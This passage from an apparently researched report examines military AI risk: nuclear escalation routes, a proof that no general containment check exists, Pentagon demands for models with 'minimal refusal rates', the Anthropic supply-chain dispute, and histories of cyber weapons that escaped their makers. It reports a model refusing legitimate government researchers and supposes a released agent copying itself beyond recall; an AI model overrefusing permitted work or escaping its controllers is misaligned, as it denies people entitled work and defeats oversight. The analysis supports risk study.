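In assessing drone swarms, Maas and colleagues focus mainly on cost and supply. They cite Anthony Aguirre's estimate that small killer drones might cost as little as 100 dollars each. If half of them succeed, 100,000 casualties would take 200,000 drones, or 20 million dollars, which he doubles to 40 million to cover delivery. At the same rate, a million casualties would take two million drones. Yet in 2019 the defence information company Janes expected buyers worldwide to acquire only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Consumers bought about five million drones in 2020, so the manufacturing capacity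 exists, but somebody would have to convert much of it to making weapons. Maas and colleagues also suspect that swarms would be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so.

The supply argument has become much weaker because both sides in the war in Ukraine have used far more small attack drones than Janes forecast, although most of these did not operate in autonomous swarms. The conclusion now depends more on how hard it would be to deliver millions of drones to several regions, and on whether a state that already has nuclear weapons would want to do so.

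Maas and colleagues see a larger danger where AI meets nuclear weapons, because there the means of killing millions already exist. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries alone. AI would only have to help bring about the decision to fire, and they describe six ways this could happen:

- A state could let AI authorise launches or choose targets.
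- AI could speed up a crisis and leave leaders less time to think.
- AI could fail in a system that nuclear forces depend on, such as an electrical grid.
- Disinformation made with AI could mislead leaders about what was happening.
- Attackers could use AI to break into the computers of a nuclear command system.
- AI could make hidden nuclear submarines easier to find, which would tempt one side to strike first or make the other fear that it would.

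These are hypothetical scenarios, and Maas and colleagues say that few states seem interested in automating the launch decision itself.

The two papers mostly address different systems. Both conclude that physical robots are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by themselves, but Dubber and Lazar stress that robots run out of supplies, while Maas and colleagues stress that nobody is making enough of them. Neither reason applies to an agent that can copy itself using very few resources. Maas and colleagues do not assess such an agent, and they discuss AI cyberattacks mainly as a threat to nuclear command, so their doubts about drone swarms are not evidence against the argument about cyber agents.

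They disagree about nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar largely set the nuclear danger aside because it is well understood and nuclear states have said they prefer to keep AI out of launch decisions. But that preference covers only one of the six routes. For example, AI-made disinformation could deceive a government into launching even if it kept AI out of the decision.

The cyber argument lacks a way for an agent to kill millions of people, and nuclear war could supply one. If a released agent spread from a power company into a network that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, officers who found it might mistake it for an enemy's attempt to disable their missiles before an attack, even if its makers never meant it to go there. Maas and colleagues use the term "catalytic escalation" for a nuclear war between two states that a third party sets off by interfering with their command systems.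 In this case, the interference would come from a program that its makers no longer controlled. Neither paper works out this case, which needs several more things to go wrong. Most of the nuclear routes do not require a release, since an AI-assisted cyberattack could start a war while its operators were still able to switch it off.

### A proof that no general safety check exists

A state worried about such accidents would want to check an agent before using it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people.

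The proof builds on the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program with a given input will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. Roughly, if there were such a procedure, someone could write a program that applied it to itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted. The proof about harm goes as follows:

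1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly answers whether running any program R on any input D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm does harm if T finishes. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets to the harmful part.
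4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T finishes.
5. This would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to AI by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program and may receive any input from the world. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

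However, the theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program. For any particular program, some checker could still be right. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. It adds that engineers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which doubts that anyone can keep a powerful AI contained, grants that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

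Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the busy beaver puzzle, which has since become a good example of the theorem's limits. One version of the puzzle is to find how long a Turing machine, a very simple abstract computer, can run before it stops, given its number of internal states. No procedure can answer this for every number of states. In 2021 the answer for five states was still unknown, with about 40 machines unresolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports a computer-checked proof that the answer is 47,176,870 steps. The proof establishes whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever stops. Programs called deciders resolved nearly all of them, and 13 machines needed individual proofs.

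Each decider recognises only certain kinds of behaviour. In *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025), a decider may answer "halt", "non-halt" or "unknown". The theorem does not rule out a checker that can answer "unknown". A cautious operator could block whatever the checker is unsure about, but this would also block some harmless actions. It would therefore not count as containment in the proof, which requires the control strategy to let harmless actions through. An air gap avoids the problem by limiting what a program can reach, so nobody has to predict what it will do. The proof relies on such a barrier when it assumes that T can run without affecting the outside world.

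Checking a real agent is still hard. The five-state value was the first new one in over 40 years, and Blanchard and colleagues think that some six-state machines pose very hard mathematical problems. A large AI model is far more complicated than these machines. Engineers use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, for tasks such as train scheduling, but Alfonseca and colleagues think it is too restrictive for a system that takes in the state of the whole world.

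An agent that changes itself is even harder to verify. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose architectures that guarantee good behaviour from the start and ensure that the system always stops. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, grants that a fixed system can be verified at a single moment, but replies that the check does not cover the system after it changes. No procedure can determine, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the system's next change to itself, though some particular systems may change themselves in provably harmless ways. An agent's owners may therefore learn little from a laboratory test about how it will behave after it has retrained itself in the field.

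The owners of a cyberweapon may want it to harm people, so they need to know whether it will harm anyone except the enemy and whether it will stop when they order it to. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 rules out a general procedure for answering these questions too, because it covers any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For a particular agent, the more practical obstacle is that its behaviour will depend on the state of foreign networks, which its makers can't fully see and the enemy can change.

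## Documents: what armed forces are asking for and which limits they remove

Armed forces write down what they want to buy, so there is documentary evidence, much of it American, on whether a state would build a capable AI system with few restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War), sent senior officials a six-page *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). In it, the department set out to become an "AI-first" force and told its staff which obstacles to remove.

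One obstacle was the usage policy, a supplier's list of what customers may not do with its model. Hegseth ordered the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Under such terms the supplier gives up its list, and only the law limits what the military may do with the model. Hegseth also ruled out models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful. His objection was to political bias, and he did not mention refusals.

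Hegseth also treated delay as an obstacle, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for how well a system's behaviour matches what its makers want. Hegseth did not define the word and may have used it more loosely, but if he meant it in the technical sense, he was choosing speed over safety, much as Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts.

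The department must be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and he created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. One of seven priority projects will develop AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). Another will give three million staff access to leading commercial models at every level of secrecy.

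In the unclassified text, Hegseth did not order anyone to connect models to enemy networks, build software that copies itself or take people out of the decision to fire. A classified annex covers further projects.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

Contract papers that The Intercept published in September 2026, after suing for them under the Freedom of Information Act, suggest that the department also wanted models that refuse less. According to its article *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the papers concern a 2025 deal with OpenAI for prototypes, worth up to 200 million dollars over two years. An amended version, labelled P00003, required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for the government, which it defined as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February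 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the signed contract contains those words. OpenAI's spokesman said the document looked like an early Pentagon draft and that the company had rejected the wording. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The government's lawyer, a Justice Department attorney, was less consistent. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. The attorney first confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI, the attorney told them to disregard the confirmation because the department needed more time to look into the matter. Days later, the attorney said that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no firm date. A contract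 update of 27 February has the same heading about Mission Models, but all the text under it is blacked out.

The dispute is about what OpenAI agreed to. If the department wrote the draft, as OpenAI says, then the department asked for a model that seldom refuses, whether or not it got one.

It is less clear how far the department wanted to go. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something milder, since the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help rank targets for drone strikes, and any army that wanted help with targeting would need a model that refuses less. The papers do not quantify "minimal" or specify which requests the model should accept. The phrase would fit a model that refuses nothing, and it might also fit one that refuses only to help make nerve gas.

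### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the department disagreed mainly over contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the mostly undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the department has had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026, Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

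In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. At a meeting on 24 February 2026 Hegseth called these concerns understandable, but said that suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflict, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

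Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks the same day. Anthropic's refusal did not leave the military short of AI. By 1 May, as Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies on classified systems.

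Hegseth had made the formal designation under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The results were:

- **27 August, California.** Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on the first statute. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and that the statute covers sabotage by an adversary, of which there was no evidence.
- **25 September, Washington.** The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute Lin's view of Anthropic's motives. It held that this second statute does not require a bad motive, while the dissenting judge thought that it did.

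Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests seldom succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives this one better odds than usual because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

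The September ruling lets the department keep Anthropic out of its contracts unless the full court steps in. The department was already preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, and had begun to deploy "military-tuned frontier AI models".

Officials have sometimes described the disagreement differently from the court record. In a television interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael complained that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development. The undisputed facts in the California case mention only two restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop, those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

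### Could a supplier stop a model in the middle of an operation?

The Pentagon's stated reason for the designation was military. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He later added that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two prohibitions, but only if the department telephoned for permission at the time. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more generally that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk to operations even if it has no wish to sabotage them. The worry is reasonable, because soldiers who depend on a model could die if it stopped working during a battle.

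The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot technically enforce its usage policy on the U.S. military. After delivering a model, the company cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov, the government version, has only a monitor that records risk scores. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

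A trained refusal, by contrast, could stop a task. The appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one government agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that refusals can interfere with legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence about a version made for the military.

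By the time of the appeal, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Such an update would be a whole new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before using.

Anthropic's lack of control over Claude Gov on military networks helped it in the California court, but it also means the company couldn't shut down a copy as a backup if the military lost control of it. The department has good reasons not to want a remote off switch, since an enemy might find and use it. But each time a supplier gives up remote control, there is one fewer party that could stop a lost system.

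Seventeen former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that developers will hesitate to build in safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation. OpenAI is some evidence against the strongest version of this fear, because it still publishes limits on military use and still has the department as a customer.

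### Which kinds of limit the documents remove

The documents are much clearer about contracts than about the limits that would keep a system from getting out.

| Limit | What the documents show | Kind of restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's bans on certain uses | The Department of War ordered "any lawful use" terms in all AI contracts | Contracts and laws |
| Refusals | The Intercept published a contract paper asking for "minimal refusal rates"; OpenAI says it rejected the wording | Refusals and classifiers |
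| Filters that block requests | Claude Gov has a monitor that cannot intervene | Refusals and classifiers |
| Human approval and network access | No order to remove either, but a project to develop agents for the kill chain | Autonomy and network access |
| Testing before use | Hegseth listed it among the areas with "blockers", and a board can waive rules that are not in statute | None of these, but it is how the military would find faults in the others |

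The contract terms that Hegseth removed would have done little to contain an AI system. The ban on autonomous warfare would have helped most, because it would have kept Claude out of some jobs in which no person approves each step. Removing refusals would matter mainly after a release, unless it has side effects.

Weaker testing is more worrying. The tests the California court described give a model realistic prompts and compare its answers with baselines and with human answers. They are a sensible way to find out whether a model gives good advice, but they would reveal much less about whether an agent left to run for a week would copy itself to another machine or ignore an instruction to stop. Tests for such behaviour take time, and an order to field new models within 30 days leaves little time for them.

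### Limits that remain

OpenAI says that its contracts with the department contain three prohibitions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes them from a company statement of 8 July: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems and no high-stakes automated decisions. Anthropic lost its place over terms that closely resemble the first two. The Intercept explains the different outcome by saying that OpenAI's agreement, as drafted, ultimately permits anything that the government considers legal. If so, the prohibitions add little to the law. OpenAI has not published the full text of the signed agreement.

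OpenAI may have other ways to monitor its AI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which draws on more than 400 pages of documents from four companies, reports that OpenAI will place its own engineers with the military, including at combat commands. The same contract has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, though The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks. Engineers working alongside the military could notice a system misbehaving sooner than staff at headquarters. But their job is also to help the military use the system, so they may not be fully independent monitors.

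The department also has its own rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which does not ban them. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent. The directive also calls for realistic testing and for designs that make unintended attacks less likely. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop the attack or get further instructions from its operator.

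For a physical weapon, that last rule comes close to a ban on letting it move beyond its controllers' reach. However, the directive's 2023 text excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so it does not cover the cyber agents that worry Dubber and Lazar. Other rules, many of them classified, govern American cyber operations, so a cyber agent may still need someone's permission.

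The directive is also easier to change than a law, because a secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. Hegseth's memorandum told officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with his orders. Testing requirements are safer where Congress has put them into statute, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive those requirements. Major weapons programmes, for example, must by law pass realistic operational tests before full production. But a language model the department obtains from a supplier under a prototype contract may not count as a major weapons programme.

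### AI laws that leave out the military

Most new AI laws were written for companies and civilian agencies. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. If a police force later used the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply to that use. The developer of a general-purpose model still has duties for the version it sells to the public, and meeting them might reveal some faults before they reach a military version.

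The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but its definition of such risks excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A company could therefore comply with the law without assessing catastrophic risks from the military's lawful use of its model.

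The laws of war still forbid attacks that do not distinguish between military targets and civilians, and a cyber agent that spread to every network it could reach would probably break that rule. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether a new weapon would be legal. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons under its own policy. These reviews cover whether a state may lawfully use a weapon, but they do not specifically require proof that the state could recall it.

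### Offensive cyber agents and other countries

The American papers show that the military is allowed to use commercial AI in cyberattacks. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations even while Anthropic was refusing to drop its two prohibitions, so these operations were never part of the dispute. The California court also cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Permission to use a model in a cyberattack can cover anything from asking it to explain a piece of code to letting it run the attack. None of these papers describes a fully autonomous agent of the kind Dubber and Lazar warn about.

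China publishes records of some of its military purchases. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University examined nearly 350 contracts for AI equipment that the Chinese armed forces and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. The contracts covered areas such as autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and electronic warfare. They predate today's language models, so they are better evidence of a broad interest in military AI than of what China is building now.

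In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China's diplomats also described a weapon much like the one in the release scenario. They listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it can learn to do more than people expect. A ban on such weapons would address the release scenario directly, but it would leave a state free to build almost anything with an off switch, whether or not the switch would work under attack.

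Russia mainly opposes new rules in its public statements and votes. In December 2023 it and three other countries voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while 152 voted in favour and China and Israel abstained. A state may oppose a treaty because it is building such a weapon, distrusts inspection or dislikes the sponsors, so the vote is weak evidence of what weapons Russia has.

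The best-known evidence about Israel is an April 2024 report in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. It said that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The army replied that Lavender was only a database for comparing intelligence sources. If the officers were right, an army can keep a rule that a person must approve each strike even after the approval has stopped working as a check. But Lavender chose targets for people to attack and did not act by itself on other computers, and nothing in the report suggests that the army lost control of it.

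### What runs on classified networks

Contracts and orders are good evidence of what officials want and what terms they have offered, but poor evidence of what a particular model can do on a secret network, including whether anyone has trained away its refusals, which tools it has, and which steps still need a person's approval. The government blacked out many of the relevant passages, including descriptions of products that it added to the four companies' contracts after signing.

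The military's actions can also differ from what officials announce. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that, after Hegseth announced the ban, American forces used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. The announcement did give the department up to six months to change suppliers. Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know. His answer is consistent with the court's finding that Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude.

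In his 20 November interview, Michael said that the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities". He is in a position to know, but outsiders cannot check this. He did not say what the models that replaced Claude are allowed to do.

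## State cyber weapons that spread beyond their targets or were stolen

Intelligence services and armed forces have already lost control of software weapons. None of the programs below contained AI. No government has admitted making any of them, so the makers named here are those identified by other governments, prosecutors or journalists.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm that damaged the centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it together, but neither country has openly admitted this. The worm reprogrammed the small industrial computers that controlled the centrifuges. Langner (2013) found in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the later of its two main versions sped up the rotors from the normal 63,000 revolutions a minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop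 and then sped them up again.

Controllers like these usually have no internet connection, so someone had to carry the worm in. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* traced 12,000 infections back to ten original ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Langner thinks the attackers targeted contractors, whose engineers would eventually plug an infected laptop or USB stick into the plant's systems. If so, the makers released the worm outside Natanz and relied on it to spread until it reached the plant.

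By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with the worm, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran, and had seen infected networks in more than 155 countries. The count left out computers that could not reach the control servers through which the worm's makers sent it instructions.

Langner thinks Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz because contractors carried it to their other clients, and those clients' contractors carried it further. Symantec also attributes the spread to contact between partner organisations. Langner rejects the popular account that a programming error in an update let the worm out of Natanz on an engineer's laptop. He says this is technically impossible because an infected controller held only the sabotage code and nothing that could infect a laptop. He adds that Stuxnet sent its makers the names and addresses of infected computers, so they apparently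 expected it to reach bystanders and accepted this.

The makers had built in several limits:

- **Choice of target.** The sabotage code ran only on controllers set up in the way it was looking for. This limit largely worked. Siemens, which made the controllers, said that the worm had done no damage to its customers. (Iran had bought its Siemens equipment secretly, in breach of an embargo.)
- **Local spread.** Stuxnet copied itself over shared networks and USB sticks and never tried random internet addresses. But many companies link distant offices and suppliers into one network through the internet, so a "local" network could cross continents.
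- **Three infections per stick.** A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers. This did not limit the total. If each of those computers infected one new stick, ten rounds would infect more than 88,000 computers.
- **An end date.** The worm stopped infecting computers after 24 June 2012, by which time it had been public knowledge for two years.

Stuxnet's makers could not call the attack off. Symantec lists an uninstall routine among the worm's functions, but Langner found nothing in it that could remove the sabotage code from an infected controller. In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the connection to the control servers. After that, Langner writes, "Stuxnet was all on its own, executing autonomously". Blocking the connection was a standard defence, but it also removed whatever ability the makers still had to restrain the worm.

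Stuxnet reportedly destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Langner estimates it set the Iranian programme back by two years, though he says no information is available on how many controllers it infected. He also argues that its makers chose to wear the machines out slowly because Iran had thousands of spares. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered the worm in June 2010. Antivirus updates, Microsoft's Windows patches and finally the worm's built-in end date stopped it from spreading.

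### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. The flaw was in the way Windows computers share files, and EternalBlue let an attacker run programs on a distant machine without a password. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying, had used it for more than five years. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said it came from the NSA. The agency has not confirmed this.

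EternalBlue was a general espionage tool with no single target, and it got out through theft or a leak. On 14 April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online with other tools. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they obtained it. Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw it exploited a month earlier, on 14 March. According to The Washington Post, the NSA had warned the company after learning of the theft.

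On 12 May, 28 days after the publication, a worm called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread between unpatched computers. It scrambled their files and demanded a ransom. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts, according to the National Audit Office, and the health service cancelled more than 19,000 appointments by its own estimate. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) found no rise in deaths at the affected hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, which denies responsibility.

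WannaCry had an accidental off switch. Before doing anything else, the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address on the day of the outbreak to track infections, and found that he had stopped most of the spread. The switch did not work on networks cut off from the internet, because the worm could not get an answer there. In August 2018, fifteen months later, a variant halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

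If the attributions are right, the exploit's makers lost control of it, and another government used it as one component of WannaCry. The makers therefore did not release WannaCry and could not have recalled it.

### NotPetya

NotPetya targeted Ukraine and struck on 27 June 2017, the day before the country's Constitution Day. In February 2018 the British government blamed the Russian military in a statement quoted by DW. Hours later the White House did the same and called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". Russia denied responsibility. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) names officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, as the developers. None of them has stood trial, and the department's announcement, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), notes that the charges are only accusations.

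The indictment describes the attack in detail:

1. The officers got into the update system of M.E.Doc, a program that many companies use to send tax information to the Ukrainian government. In April, May and June 2017 they added hidden code to its updates.
2. The hidden code collected the official registration numbers of the companies using each computer, so the officers could find out which organisations they had reached.
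3. On 27 June, from 12:14 to 3:31 p.m. Moscow time, they diverted computers that were looking for an update to a server of their own in France, which sent them NotPetya.
4. NotPetya spread to other computers on the same network with stolen passwords. If that failed, it used EternalBlue or a related exploit. It then scrambled the files and displayed a ransom note.

The ransom note was a ruse, because the makers could not decrypt the files even for victims who paid. They also could not stop the program once it was running on someone else's network.

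At 2:23 p.m. Moscow time, just over two hours after the launch, NotPetya infected a computer at Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, through a connection to another infected organisation. The server in France was still sending out copies. Heritage Valley lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week. NotPetya apparently also hit its own side, a risk that worries commanders. The Russian state oil company Rosneft reported an attack the same day.

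CyOTE (2025), an American programme on the security of industrial systems, reports that NotPetya spread to at least 65 countries, with about 75 percent of reported infections in Ukraine. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. The weapon mostly hit the country it was aimed at, but the damage elsewhere was enough to disrupt some of the world's largest companies.

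The usual figure for the total damage, 10 billion dollars, comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired (quoted in Xanni, 2018). The losses of individual victims are better documented. According to the indictment, the attack cost a large American drug company more than 500 million dollars, FedEx about 400 million and Heritage Valley more than 2 million. Axios reports that it cost the Danish shipping company Maersk 300 million. These four losses add up to about 1.2 billion, so most of the 10 billion depends on an assessment whose method is not public.

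Nobody found an off switch for NotPetya, but it stopped spreading within days, partly because it disabled the computers it ran on and partly because companies disconnected their networks. Repairs took much longer. According to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History*, Maersk had no backups of its 150 or so domain controllers, the servers that check who may log in, and lost all but one. The remaining one was in an office in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline just before the attack.

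### Agent.BTZ

In 2008 someone plugged an infected USB stick into a laptop connected to US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. The worm on it, Agent.BTZ, spread unnoticed to unclassified and classified military networks. It could search for data, send what it found to a remote server and let outsiders in.

William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the USB stick. In 2016 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security linked Agent.BTZ to Russian intelligence, which has not admitted making it. Some people who had worked on the clean-up told Wired that they doubted a spy agency was responsible, and the worm was a variant of a common one called SillyFDC. If Russian intelligence did make it, the worm reached its presumed target, the American military, but it also spread elsewhere.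 The security company Kaspersky reported finding it on about 13,800 computers in 100 countries in 2013.

There is no public account of what it stole. On a network with no link to the outside, a worm like this can copy itself but can't send data out, so the damage to the most secret networks may have been small.

The military banned USB sticks, turned off the Windows feature that ran programs from them automatically, and cleaned its computers one by one. The Washington Post reported in 2011 that NSA specialists had also found a way to answer the worm's requests for instructions with an order to shut down. The clean-up took nearly 14 months. The Pentagon owned the infected computers and could order its staff to hand them over, but a state that had lost an AI system on foreign networks would have no such authority.

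### What went wrong in more than one case

Operators can do little to recall a program when they don't know where its copies are or can't reach them. NotPetya spread faster than its makers could follow. Within two hours it was already in Pennsylvania, so the GRU officers could not have recalled it by switching off their server. Stuxnet spread far more slowly and sent reports to its makers, but only from computers with an internet connection, so they had the least information about the isolated networks they cared about most.

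EternalBlue shows how quickly others can reuse a lost weapon. Two hostile states allegedly put it into worms within 74 days of its publication. Langner expected others to imitate Stuxnet too, at much lower cost. He estimated that well over half of its development cost had gone into hiding the attack, which an imitator who did not mind discovery could skip. NotPetya used EternalBlue only as a fallback when stolen passwords failed, and it spread through Heritage Valley using passwords. Some of NotPetya's damage would therefore have happened even if the NSA had never lost the exploit, though nobody has worked out how much.

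USB sticks carried Stuxnet and Agent.BTZ onto isolated networks. The isolation failed because people needed to move files on and off those networks to do their jobs. WannaCry and NotPetya could spread without USB sticks because their victims' computers were already connected.

Slow patching helped every worm that relied on a flaw in Windows. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw EternalBlue exploited 59 days before WannaCry struck and 105 days before NotPetya did. Hospitals and factories are often slow to install patches because an update can break expensive equipment. Software makers can also be slow to release them. In April 2009, a security magazine published one of the flaws Stuxnet used, and Microsoft did not repair it until September 2010.

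Secrecy delayed the warnings. An agency that wants to keep using a flaw can't tell the software's maker about it. If The Washington Post's report is right, the NSA kept quiet for more than five years about the flaw that the Shadow Brokers later exposed, and told the maker only after the exploit was stolen. The warning still had some use, because it came a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Stuxnet's makers could hardly warn the worm's accidental victims without admitting that they had attacked Iran. Even the Pentagon, which was a victim of Agent.BTZ and not its maker, didn't publicly confirm the breach until 2010. If a government lost an AI system, data centres that might be running copies would need a warning within hours.

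### How far the comparison with AI holds

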